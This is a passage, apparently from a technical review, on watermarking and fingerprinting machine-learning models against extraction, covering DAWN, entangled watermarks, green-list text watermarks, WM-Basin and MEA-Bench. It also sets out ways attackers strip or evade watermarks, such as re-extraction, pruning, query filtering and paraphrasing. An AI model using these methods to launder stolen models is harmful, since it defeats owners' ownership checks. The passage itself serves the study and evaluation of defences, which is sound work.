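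### Marking the surrogate instead of the victim

The attacker never sends the owner's triggers, so *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) picks triggers from the queries the attacker does send. The system sits between the victim model and its clients and answers a small share of queries wrongly. A client who trains a surrogate on the answers also trains it to make these mistakes.

1. DAWN combines each query $x$ with a secret key $K$ in a keyed hash, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The output has 256 bits.
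2. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and marks the query if $\text{HMAC}(K,x)_{0\text{–}127} < r \times 2^{128}$, where $r$ is the share of answers the owner wants to alter.
3. For a marked query, the other 128 bits determine how DAWN shuffles the victim's highest class probabilities, so that a wrong class comes out on top.
4. The query and its wrong answer join that client's trigger set. The owner publishes a time-stamped commitment to each client's set.

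The same picture always gets the same answer, so submitting it twice doesn't reveal the watermark. But a slightly altered copy would have a completely different hash, and two different answers to near-identical pictures would reveal it. Szyller and colleagues therefore suggest hashing the victim model's internal features, which barely change, instead of the raw picture. In a separate test on digits, more than 85% of marked pictures kept consistent answers when the alterations were small. The extraction experiments hashed the raw picture.

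The owner sets $r$ by dividing the number of triggers needed for a reliable test by the number of queries needed for a useful surrogate. Szyller and colleagues assumed a service with a million clients and required half the triggers to match, with the overall chance of a false match below $2^{-64}$. This takes 109 triggers for ten classes, and the number falls as classes are added because guessing becomes harder. They then ran the Knockoff Nets attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

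| Victim's task | Classes | Triggers needed | Answers altered | Surrogate's accuracy without DAWN | Surrogate's accuracy with DAWN | Triggers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 47 | 0.047% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 109 | 0.109% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Everyday objects | 256 | 27 | 0.027% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

All three surrogates passed the test easily. The paper elsewhere gives 72.5% for traffic signs, which would also pass. Surrogates built by altering a few seed pictures reproduced between 71% and 100% of their triggers.

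Knockoff Nets is an easy test for DAWN because the attack sends unrelated photographs. These usually have no right answer among the victim's classes, so a deliberately wrong label attracts no attention. An attacker who sends real bird photographs might notice a sparrow labelled as an albatross, but Szyller and colleagues assume that attackers don't know which labels to expect. Even an attacker who did would have trouble telling DAWN's deliberate errors from the victim's own. The CIFAR-10 victim mislabels about 5% of ordinary pictures by accident, roughly 50 times as many as DAWN mislabels on purpose.

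### Who else gets the wrong answers

DAWN cannot distinguish attackers from customers, so it gives both the same share of false answers. Szyller and colleagues put the resulting loss of accuracy at 0.03% to 0.5% and call it negligible, which it probably is for low-stakes uses such as sorting holiday photos.

Deliberate wrong answers are harder to accept in medicine. At a rate of 0.1%, a clinic that sends 10,000 retina images would get about ten false grades. Ten more errors would hardly affect the statistics of the retina classifier in the earlier experiments, which was already wrong 29% of the time. But the owner would introduce these errors on purpose, knowing the model's real answer, and a patient could go untreated because of one. The same objection applies to any use in which a single wrong answer can do serious harm.

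Sybil accounts also increase the share of answers the owner must alter. The hash depends on the picture and not on the account, so a surrogate trained on the pooled answers still contains all the triggers, but each account's own trigger set is smaller. If 100 accounts share the CIFAR-10 attack, each one holds about one trigger, too few to prove anything. For the classifier of everyday objects, Szyller and colleagues calculate that they could identify each of 35 colluding accounts while altering less than 1% of answers. At the same rate per account, 1,000 accounts would require false answers to 27% of queries. An owner facing networks as large as those Anthropic described would have to link the accounts first and then pool their trigger sets.

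### Losing DAWN's watermark

DAWN's watermark survives only if the surrogate memorises DAWN's mistakes, and some common training techniques discourage memorisation. Szyller and colleagues tested two of these techniques with an attacker who had the victim's whole training set, with 250 triggers hidden in it. Large pretrained networks like those used in the Knockoff attack still reproduced most of the triggers. But one small CIFAR-10 surrogate reproduced only 25% of them at the end of training, compared with 73% under ordinary training, and its accuracy fell by only one point.

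Szyller and colleagues reply that an owner can accept a lower share of matches. This is reasonable for 250 triggers, but they recommend 109 for ten classes. A guesser would reach a quarter of those, about 27 matches, about once in 140,000 tries. With a million clients, about seven innocent clients' trigger sets would match that well by chance. Twenty-seven matches would be much better evidence against one client whom the owner already suspected, perhaps because of an alarm from a query monitor. The attacker needs labelled test pictures to find training settings that weaken the watermark without ruining the surrogate.

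A second round of extraction damages the watermark more than the first. DAWN does not alter the answers of the attacker's own surrogate, so Szyller and colleagues measured how much of the watermark remained in a second copy trained on the surrogate's answers to 100,000 new photographs.

| Victim's task | First surrogate's accuracy | Second surrogate's accuracy | Triggers left in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
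| Traffic signs | 97.7% | 97.3% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 11.9% |
| Everyday objects | 72.0% | 71.0% | 9.7% |

None of these copies passes the test, and the CIFAR-10 copy matches hardly more often than guessing would. Like the older watermarks, DAWN fails here because the new queries don't include the triggers. The attacker loses between 0.4 and 3.6 points of accuracy.

Szyller and colleagues concede that DAWN cannot protect a model from an attacker with unlimited natural data, but they expect it to work when data are scarce. In their tests, attackers who had only a few seed pictures lost far more accuracy in the second round, with a digit surrogate falling from 71% to 49%. Their example of scarce data is medical imaging, so DAWN offers the best protection in a field where its false answers are hardest to justify.

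### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues change how the owner trains the victim, not the answers it gives. For example, their triggers can be handwritten 1s with a small white square added, labelled as 9s. They found that in a network trained with ordinary watermarks, these pictures activate different neurons from ordinary digits. The network has in effect learned two separate tasks, and an attacker who sends ordinary digits copies only one of them. If the same neurons were used for both tasks, an attacker who copied how the victim recognises 9s would also copy its response to the white square.

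To bring this about, they measure how thoroughly the triggers mix with real pictures of the target class inside the network. The measure is the soft nearest neighbour loss:

$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2/T}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of features that a layer computes for picture $i$, $y_i$ records whether the picture is a trigger or a real 9, and $T$ controls how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. The fraction is the share of a picture's close neighbours that belong to its own group. If triggers and real 9s form separate clusters, the fraction is nearly 1, so its logarithm and the SNNL are both close to 0. If two groups of equal size are completely mixed, the fraction is about ½ and the SNNL is about 0.69.

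Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \kappa \sum_{l} \text{SNNL}_l$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy and the sum runs over the network's layers. Because of the minus sign, more mixing means a lower total. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk for a more durable watermark. It applies only to the occasional batches that contain triggers, and is zero for the rest.

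Jia and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary trigger set. The attacker knew the victim's architecture and had its training data without the labels. The table shows the percentage of triggers that received the secret label, minus the percentage that an unmarked model would label that way.

| Task | Accuracy cost, in points | Ordinary: victim | Ordinary: surrogate | Entangled: victim | Entangled: surrogate |
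|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 100% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 0.2 | 98.8% | 9.0% | 87.8% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words | 0.6 | 98.7% | 3.6% | 96.5% | 41.7% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 3.3 | 75.6% | 5.7% | 94.2% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 19.9% | 7.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 67.9% | 21.6% |

On average, the surrogates kept 38% of the entangled triggers and 6% of the ordinary ones, and entanglement lowered the victims' accuracy by 0.8 points. This attacker's queries came from the same distribution as the victim's training data. Query monitors have the most trouble with such an attacker, so it is encouraging that the watermark can survive extraction by one.

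The first three rows of the table are convincing, but the two CIFAR rows are less so because the victim models had barely learned the ordinary watermark. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate kept nearly all of that weak watermark. Adi and colleagues had reached 100% on both datasets with different triggers, so a stronger ordinary watermark was evidently possible. The results also varied a lot between training runs. For spoken words, the average was 42%, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

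Watermark retention was worst for the deeper networks and harder tasks, which are closer to what a company would sell. The images were at most 32 × 32 pixels, and the CIFAR-100 victim model was only 54% accurate. Jia and colleagues say that the method works less well as the number of classes grows and that scaling it up remains an open problem. The method also requires training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

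"Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction" reports that an owner needs fewer than 100 queries to claim ownership of a surrogate with 95% confidence. This is a much lower standard than DAWN's, since it allows one false accusation for every 20 unrelated models tested. Because the triggers all have the same label, an unrelated classifier that happened to classify a 1 with a white mark as a 9 would match many of them at once. The method chooses the position of the mark to avoid this.

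### Attempts to remove an entangled watermark

A standard way to remove hidden behaviour from a network is pruning, which deletes the neurons that ordinary pictures rarely activate. It failed here because ordinary pictures activate the same neurons as the triggers. An attacker had to lose more than 40 points of accuracy to bring trigger matches below 20%. When half the neurons were pruned and the rest retrained, about 20% of the triggers still worked.

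An attacker who knows the method can try to separate the triggers from the target class, but has to guess which two classes the owner used. With ten classes, there are 90 ordered pairs. On the clothing task, a wrong guess reduced matches from 49% to 23%, which Jia and colleagues say is still enough to claim ownership with about 30 queries. A correct guess reduced matches to 6%.

The attacker can also leave the watermark in place and stop the owner from detecting it. Jia and colleagues simulated a surrogate behind a filter that gives random answers to unusual queries. Two standard filters caught 93% and 99.9% of the triggers, but they also caught ordinary pictures, which lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 8.6 and 7.0 points. Jia and colleagues consider this loss too large, but some attackers would probably accept it, since a clothing classifier with about 83% accuracy may still be worth having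 if the alternative is to label the data and train one honestly.

### Fingerprints that leave the victim unchanged

A company that has already released its model, or that refuses to give any false answers, can still check a suspect model for a fingerprint, a trait that the victim model has without any watermark being added. *Dataset Inference* (Maini and colleagues, 2021) relies on the victim's training data. A surrogate learns about those data through the victim's answers, so the owner tests whether the suspect behaves differently on the private training examples than on comparable examples that were not in the victim's training data.

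Lukas and colleagues (2021) use conferrable adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. It is conferrable if surrogates of the victim make the same mistake but independently trained models do not. The owner searches for such inputs and keeps them secret. They work much like a trigger set, except that the victim already makes these mistakes without being trained to.

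In the slides *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* (2023), N. Asokan, a co-author of the DAWN paper, says that finding conferrable examples takes a lot of computation and that dataset inference may produce false positives. Dataset inference has an advantage, though, for owners who also need to protect the people in their training data. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one example, interferes with the memorisation that trigger sets depend on. In tests on digits that Asokan reports, it reduced trigger matches from 97% to 36%, but dataset inference worked as well as before.

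### Robustness in wider tests

A watermark's inventors choose which attacks to test it against, so their results tend to be favourable. Lukas and colleagues (2022) examined many schemes together in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* Asokan cites that study as showing that existing trigger-set watermarks do not withstand newer removal attacks, and adds that such schemes protect only against theft of the model file itself. The second-round results for DAWN also show that a scheme can keep 100% of its triggers under the attack it was designed for and almost none after one more step.

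More recent work suggests that a watermark might sometimes hinder the copying itself. Wang and Luan cite a 2025 finding that planting a backdoor, a hidden response to secret inputs, in a model can make later extraction less effective. A trigger set is a backdoor that the owner plants. But the older experiments give little reason to count on this effect. In five of the six tests by Jia and colleagues, surrogates copied from victims with entangled watermarks were within half a percentage point as accurate as those copied from victims with ordinary watermarks. DAWN clearly hurt only one of six surrogates, a digit classifier whose accuracy fell from 95% to 79%.

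### Access to the suspect

All of these schemes require the owner to query the suspect model, but the number of queries is small. DAWN's recommended trigger sets contain 27 to 109 pictures, and Szyller and colleagues estimate that a judge with one graphics processor could check a suspect model against 100,000 clients' trigger sets in seven hours.

Getting access to the suspect model is harder. Szyller and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who keep the surrogate for private use. Even a public service may not give the original model's owner the access the test requires. When Jia and colleagues adapted a stolen classifier of German traffic signs to a different collection of signs, the watermark survived, but they had to replace the model's output layer before they could check for it. An outsider who can only send queries cannot replace that layer, and would need the suspect model's owner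 to hand it over, either voluntarily or under a court order.

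## Do watermarks in generated text pass to a model trained on it?

A trigger set tends to disappear during extraction because the attacker never sends its secret inputs. The owner of a language model can avoid this problem by watermarking every reply, so that any replies an attacker collects for training carry the watermark. The watermark is a slight preference for certain words, which the owner can measure with a secret key. It helps against extraction only if the surrogate also learns the preference, and the evidence for that is mixed. One team detected the watermark in most of its surrogates, while another found no reliable trace in any.

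*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, and that new regulation encourages the practice.

### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme in 2023 and describe it again in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The watermark changes these scores before the model chooses:

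1. A keyed hash, like the one in DAWN, turns the last few tokens of the text into a number.
2. This number selects a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as the green list. All other tokens are red.
3. The system adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, and the model then chooses its next token as usual.

The hash changes with every new token, so a word that is green in one place may be red in the next.

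Adding $\delta$ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 when $\delta$ is 2. If the green tokens together had a 25% chance of coming next, the watermark raises it to 71%. But if the model is 99% sure of one red token, the green tokens' chance rises only from 1% to 7%. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) notes that a watermark has little effect when the next token is nearly certain. A page of arithmetic therefore carries a weaker watermark than an essay.

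To check a text, the owner recomputes the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. This requires the key but not the model. If $|s|$ of the $T$ tokens are green, the z-score is

$$z = \frac{|s| - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

The z-score is the number of green tokens above the average for unmarked text, divided by the standard deviation. With a 25% green list, 100 tokens generated with the watermark might include 71 green ones. This gives a z-score of 10.6, so one paragraph is enough to detect the watermark.

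A surrogate's preference for green tokens is usually much weaker. If 26.5% of its tokens are green, 1,000 tokens contain 265 green ones instead of the expected 250, and $z$ is 1.1, which unmarked text would reach about one time in seven. With 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 3.5, which unmarked text would reach about one time in 3,800. The owner can get the extra text by sending the suspect model more questions, whereas a query monitor has to wait for the attacker to send more queries.

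The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which is wrong when a model repeats itself. The same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so if the last word of a phrase is green once, it is green every time the phrase recurs. Suppose an unmarked model writes 1,000 tokens, 100 of which are the last word of the same stock phrase, and that word happens to be green. If a quarter of the other 900 tokens are green, the total is 325 and $z$ is 5.5. If tokens were independent, a score this high would occur by chance about once in 50 million tries, but here it happened because one word was green, which had a one-in-four chance. The owner therefore has to count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once.

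Even then, the z-score is an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that it produces more false positives than expected. An exact binomial test is strictly valid only if the scheme colours each token independently, but the original scheme fixes the size of the green list.

### How a surrogate picks up the habit

Suppose that after the word "results", the green list contains "suggest" but not "show". The victim then writes "results suggest" more often than it otherwise would. A surrogate trained on its replies learns to favor "suggest" in that position, just as it learns the victim's other word patterns. This happens even if the attacker doesn't know the key or that there is one.

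However, the surrogate can learn the preference only from sequences that recur in its training data. How much it learns therefore depends heavily on the watermark's window, which is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. With a window of one token, the same sequences recur often, but with a window of three, many appear too rarely for the surrogate to learn from them.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that watermarked text leaves a strong trace in a model fine-tuned on it, while ordinary generated text leaves little to detect in the most realistic situations. Their work extended the study of "radioactivity" from images to language models. In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues had marked training images imperceptibly and, as Chang and colleagues recount, could detect the effect on a model even when only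 1% of its data was marked. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, had studied the related question of whether a model can learn to produce a watermark itself.

How the owner looks for the watermark depends on their access to the suspect model. With open weights, the owner can run the suspect model on text generated by the victim model and check at each position whether the suspect model's top prediction is a green token. This tests the suspect model on the contexts where it had the best chance to learn the watermark.

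An owner who can only query the suspect model has to test the text it generates. The black-box test by Sander and colleagues counts a token only if the sequence of tokens before it also occurs in a separate sample of the victim's watermarked text, because a model trained on the victim's output is unlikely to have learned the watermark's preferences after other sequences. When Chang and colleagues re-ran this test, they also excluded tokens whose preceding sequence appeared in the prompt, and they counted each combination of token and preceding sequence only once.

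Their results confirm that the black-box test depends on repetition. They trained the same small model on watermarked replies from several victims, using a three-token window. Surrogates trained on replies from gpt-oss-120B repeated 65% of their two-word sequences, and the test caught 18% of these surrogates at a false positive rate of 5%. Surrogates trained on replies from Llama-3.1-8B repeated 92% of their two-word sequences, and the test caught 93% of these surrogates.

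### Watermarks designed for distillation

The green-list scheme pushes all green tokens equally, whether or not a surrogate is likely to remember them. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead choose the push according to its expected effect on a surrogate. The owner doesn't know which model the attacker will train, so a proxy model stands in for it. The victim chooses its next token $x$ with probability

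$$P(x) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log q(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\Big)$$

where $q(x)$ is the victim's own probability for the token, $\tau$ is the temperature (which controls how random its choices are) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the watermark. The method calculates $\Delta$ from the proxy's predictions so as to raise the green-list probability that the owner will later measure. In principle, this spends the available distortion on tokens that will leave a trace. It also relies on the proxy resembling the attacker's model in the relevant respects.

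GINSEW (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023) hides a periodic signal in the victim model's word choices. To test whether a suspect model was trained on that text, the owner looks for a peak at the secret frequency in the suspect's output. ReasMark (Lv and colleagues, 2026) aims to trace a distilled model's reasoning back to the victim, so it suits cases where the attacker collects worked solutions.

### Looking for the watermark through another model

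Chang and colleagues at Meta began with surrogates whose weights they could inspect. They trained two copies of the same model, one on watermarked replies and the other on unwatermarked replies to the same maths questions. Both copies learned maths, so the researchers could isolate the change due to the watermark by removing the change the copies had in common.

They then altered the weights of the marked surrogate. A small step in the watermark's direction erased the trace, but much larger steps in the direction associated with maths left it detectable. They call the region of weights where the trace stays detectable a "watermark basin". They expected ordinary further training to move a model mostly in other directions, leaving the trace intact.

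An owner who can only send queries cannot see these weights. Their detector, WM-Basin, instead estimates what would happen if another model learned from the suspect's text:

1. The owner chooses a small open model as a probe. For any text, the owner can calculate the probe's gradient, a list of the weight changes that would make the text more likely.
2. The victim answers 512 questions with the real watermark key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that the owner has never used for customers. The owner calculates an average gradient for each key.
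3. The suspect answers 1,900 other questions from the same field, and the owner calculates its average gradient in the same way.
4. All these gradients look alike because all the texts are worked maths solutions. The owner uses 43 ordinary models to find the 100 main directions they share, and removes them.
5. The owner compares the direction of what remains of the suspect's gradient with that of each key, and ranks the keys by similarity.

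The p-value comes from the rank of the real key:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{1 + \text{all decoys}}$$

If two of the 999 decoys match at least as well as the real key, $p$ is 3/1,000, or 0.003. Comparing the real key with decoys avoids assuming that tokens are independent. A repeated phrase may favour some keys, but if the suspect model was not trained on watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to benefit than a decoy.

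In the main experiment, the victim was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with a watermark called TextSeal. TextSeal uses the key to steer the random draw between tokens instead of raising the probability of green tokens. Chang and colleagues trained surrogates from 24 starting models, each on 1,900 maths solutions. The table compares WM-Basin with the black-box test by Sander and colleagues on 1,200 surrogates for each window size.

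| Watermark window | WM-Basin, 1% false positives | WM-Basin, 0.1% | Older test, 1% false positives | Older test, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 86% | 79% | 52% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 78% | 66% | 29% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 65% | 45% | 7% | 1% |

WM-Basin mostly missed surrogates that had failed to learn maths, some of which scored below 2% on a school maths test. An owner would lose little by missing those. In at least one important exception, surrogates based on Qwen3-8B-Base scored 87%, but WM-Basin caught only 24% of them with a three-token window at the strictest threshold.

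The older test can also perform somewhat better than the table shows. It improved by 8 to 30 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate when Chang and colleagues gave more weight to positions where the victim's choice had been uncertain. WM-Basin still did at least as well at every threshold they could compare.

Both tests were weaker at lower temperatures, where the victim nearly always outputs its most likely token. With a three-token window and a 1% false positive rate, halving the temperature reduced detection from 99% to 51% for WM-Basin and from 9% to 2% for the older test. With a one-token window, WM-Basin still detected every surrogate.

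False positive rates mostly match the stated rates. None of 50 surrogates trained on unwatermarked replies from the same victim was flagged. Across 1,000 keys tested on unrelated models at a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the typical key gave a false match in 4.3% of tests, but the worst did so in about a quarter. An owner could check a key against unrelated models before using it.

### What the owner has to know

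WM-Basin needs no access to the suspect model's weights or probabilities. Preparing the 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor, and testing each suspect model then takes about 1.6 hours. This is little computing time for a company that trains large language models.

The owner has to guess what the attacker extracted. In the main experiment, the owner's test questions came from the same collection as the attacker's, and the owner used the same standing instruction to the model. Chang and colleagues ran a separate test on 100 surrogates with neutral instructions and included questions on other subjects. With a one-token window and a 1% false positive rate, WM-Basin caught all the surrogates when the questions came from the original collection and 74% when they came from another collection of maths problems. It caught only 14% with school maths questions, 5% with programming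 and 1% with ordinary chat.

A negative result therefore means little unless the owner tests the right skill. An owner whose query monitor has recorded an extraction campaign, as Anthropic's did, may know which skill to test.

Detection also depends on how much of the training data is watermarked. With a three-token window, WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10% or less of the 1,900 training solutions carried the watermark, but it caught more than 90% of surrogates once the share reached 75%. A commercial surrogate may learn from many sources, so the victim's replies could easily make up less than 10% of its training data. But 10% of 1,900 is only 190 solutions, and the test doesn't show whether the low share or the low number prevented detection. A surrogate trained on 13 million watermarked replies might carry a detectable trace even if they were a small part of its training data.

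### After further training

An attacker usually keeps training a surrogate after it has learned from the victim. Chang and colleagues trained their surrogates further on data without a watermark and tested them again. The table gives detection rates for the one-token window at a false positive rate of 5%. Before this further training, WM-Basin detected nearly all of the surrogates.

| Further training | WM-Basin | Older test, queries only | Older test, open weights |
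|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions in programming and science | 3% | 39% | 92% |
| Worked maths solutions in eight languages | 33% | 63% | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning on school maths | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100% | 57% | 100% |

In the first row, WM-Basin did no better than chance. The attacker's training used only 1,900 examples and raised the surrogates' average score on school maths by 4.8 points. The older test was more useful here, although it did worse in the main experiment.

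Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, did not remove the trace, but it hardly changed the surrogates. It moved their weights by a total distance of 0.05 to 0.24, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for training on worked solutions. A company would probably train for much longer, so these tests are weak evidence about a finished commercial product. Compressing the model also had little effect on the trace, unless the compression was severe enough to ruin the model's maths.

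Chang and colleagues argue that the watermark remains in the weights even when the text no longer shows it. The apparent support in the last column comes from a test on the same replies the surrogate was trained on. In an appendix, they acknowledge that this result shows the surrogate still remembered those replies, not that the watermark survived in the weights. On new prompts, the open-weight test caught 41 to 87 percentage points fewer surrogates. Still, an owner who had kept the replies sent to suspicious accounts and obtained the weights could run the more favourable test on those replies.

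### Three schemes that left no consistent trace

The MEA-Bench results are much less encouraging. Liu and colleagues used the benchmark to test three watermarks that should pass to a surrogate: a green-list watermark with the radioactivity test, antidistillation fingerprinting, and GINSEW. The attacks, which each collected 1,000 replies, included SeqKD, which uses ordinary prompts; QEDKS, which generates its own prompts; and SODA, which trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's replies to its own. For every marked surrogate, they trained an unmarked one for comparison. A lower p-value or a higher signal-to-noise ratio means stronger evidence of a watermark.

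| Test | SeqKD: unmarked | SeqKD: marked | QEDKS: unmarked | QEDKS: marked | SODA: unmarked | SODA: marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity, p-value | 0.36 | 0.32 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting, p-value | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| GINSEW, signal-to-noise ratio × 10²⁰ | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Antidistillation fingerprinting left no detectable trace. Liu and colleagues report that GINSEW separated marked from unmarked surrogates most clearly under QEDKS, where the ratio increased more than twentyfold. This increase is probably noise, because all the ratios are practically zero and the unmarked SODA surrogate scored higher than any marked one.

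More worryingly, the radioactivity test gave $p = 2.6 \times 10^{-8}$ for a surrogate trained without watermarked text, a result that should happen by chance about once in 38 million tests. The marked surrogate, trained on watermarked text, scored almost the same, so the watermark cannot explain either score. An owner who tested only the marked surrogate would have mistaken its score for very strong evidence of the watermark.

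The MEA-Bench paper doesn't explain this score. The test may have produced it by treating related tokens as independent, as in the example of the repeated phrase. QEDKS builds about half of its questions from templates, which could lead a surrogate to write in recurring patterns. Trying a few hundred decoy keys on the same surrogate would show whether the real key stood out, which is a good reason to prefer a ranking test even when the older test seems to give a smaller p-value.

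### Was the attack too small?

With only 1,000 replies, a surrogate may not see the same sequence often enough to learn the watermark's preferences. The campaigns Anthropic reported were at least 150 times as large. MEA-Bench did not test its watermarks with larger budgets, so it does not show whether they would leave a trace in an attack of that size.

But Chang and colleagues got strong results with less than twice as many replies, so the number of replies is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two experiments also differed in other ways.

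| | *Watermark Basins*, main experiment | MEA-Bench, SeqKD |
|---|---|---|
| Replies used for training | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Maximum length of a reply | 8,192 tokens | 1,536 tokens |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 |
| Adapter rank | 512 | 16 |
| Watermark window | 1 to 3 tokens | 4 tokens for radioactivity, 2 for antidistillation fingerprinting |

Both teams trained a small add-on, called an adapter, and left the model's original weights unchanged. The adapter's rank determines how much it can learn. When Chang and colleagues reduced the rank from 512 to 16, the value used in MEA-Bench, WM-Basin's detection rate with a three-token window fell from 100% to 16%. Training for a single pass through the data had a smaller effect, with detection still at 78%.

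Window size probably matters even more for the radioactivity result. In the main experiment by Chang and colleagues, the older test detected only 7% of surrogates with a three-token window and a 1% false positive rate. MEA-Bench used the same family of test with a four-token window, a smaller adapter and shorter replies, so its failure to find a trace is about what one would expect from Chang and colleagues' result.

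The SeqKD surrogate may also have learned too little from the victim to pick up its watermark. Its similarity to the victim's replies was −0.02, on a scale where unrelated English text scores around zero, so the attack had barely copied the victim's way of writing. This can't be the full explanation, because in another MEA-Bench experiment the surrogate reached 0.37 and the radioactivity test still found nothing significant. But that surrogate had started as a capable chatbot, and its replies may have resembled the victim's before the attack.

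On balance, the training set-up explains the missing traces better than the number of replies does. More replies would probably leave a stronger watermark, especially with a short window, but this needs testing. The false match is an error even with few replies, since an unmarked surrogate should not match however many are used.

### A fingerprint that matched the wrong models

Liu and colleagues also tested DuFFin, a fingerprinting method that measures how often a suspect model's answers to multiple-choice questions match the victim's. The theory is that a copy's answers should match more often than an unrelated model's. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and all the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B.

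| Model | Role | Agreement with victim on 508 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Copy | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not extracted, starting point for the copies | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Copy | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Copy | 25.2% |

The AUC, a standard measure of such a ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5. Here, three copies and four controls make 12 pairs, and the copy scored higher in only two, so the AUC is 0.167.

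The two highest-scoring controls come from the victim's developer and probably share much of the victim's training. They are poor examples of unrelated models, but removing them raises the AUC only to 0.33. Two of the copies also agreed with the victim slightly less than their starting model had. DuFFin seems to have detected similarity between related models, and training on an attacker's 1,000 replies did little to create that similarity. Three copies are too few to estimate how well the method works in general, but these results give an owner no reason to rely on it.

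### Rewriting the replies before training

An attacker who suspects a watermark can have a second model reword the victim's replies before training on them. Rewording replaces some of the victim's token choices, which removes part of the watermark. It also requires running the second model on every reply the attacker has collected.

With a one-token window in *Watermark Basins*, WM-Basin still caught every surrogate after light rewording, at a false positive rate of 5%. Detection fell to 33% after moderate rewording and 13% after heavy rewording. With a three-token window, it fell from 100% to 90% after light rewording, 5% after moderate rewording and 0% after heavy rewording. Each figure comes from only 15 to 20 surrogates, but the decline is too large to be due to chance.

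Rewording the solutions did not reduce the surrogates' measured ability. Surrogates trained on reworded solutions scored above 77% on school maths, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals. Chang and colleagues could still detect moderate rewording in most cases if they had both the surrogate's weights and the reworded solutions, but the original model's owner would not normally have the reworded solutions.

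Rewriting the replies harmed the surrogate more in MEA-Bench. Liu and colleagues ran the SeqKD attack with replies that had been either paraphrased by a program or translated into French and back. For replies marked for the radioactivity test, the surrogate's average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.1% after paraphrasing and to 48.6% after translation. Its similarity to the victim fell from 0.38 to 0.17 after paraphrasing and to 0.09 after translation. An attacker who only wants a capable model could accept the paraphrased version, since the loss of similarity matters mainly to someone trying to imitate the victim's style.

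The benchmark provides less evidence on whether rewriting removes a watermark, because there was no clear watermark to remove. The radioactivity p-value was 0.31 for the marked surrogate, 0.53 after paraphrasing and 0.80 after translation. The rise is what one would expect if rewriting weakened a watermark, but all three values are consistent with an unmarked model. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about the other two schemes, for which marked surrogates scored no higher than unmarked ones even before rewriting. They also cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues that examined removal before and after distillation and, like MEA-Bench, measured how much knowledge and how much of the watermark the surrogate retained.

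The quality of the rewriting probably explains much of the difference in how much performance the trained models lost. Chang and colleagues used a capable language model and kept the final answers unchanged, while translating text into French and back can damage calculations or code. Their results are the better guide to a well-funded attacker, who will also have a capable model. A text watermark is likely to work against such an attacker only if they don't know about it or don't bother to remove it.

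## Is a watermark match good evidence of theft?

Suppose an owner tests a suspect model and finds the watermark. To accuse its maker of theft, the owner has to establish three things:

- The suspect model really carries the watermark, so the match is not a coincidence or a fault in the test.
- The watermark came from the owner's model.
- The maker of the suspect model copied the owner's model without permission.

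A watermark match usually comes with a tiny probability that an unrelated model would match by coincidence. That probability doesn't show how the watermark got into the model, and it can be badly wrong if the accuser is dishonest.

### Triggers that innocent models also match

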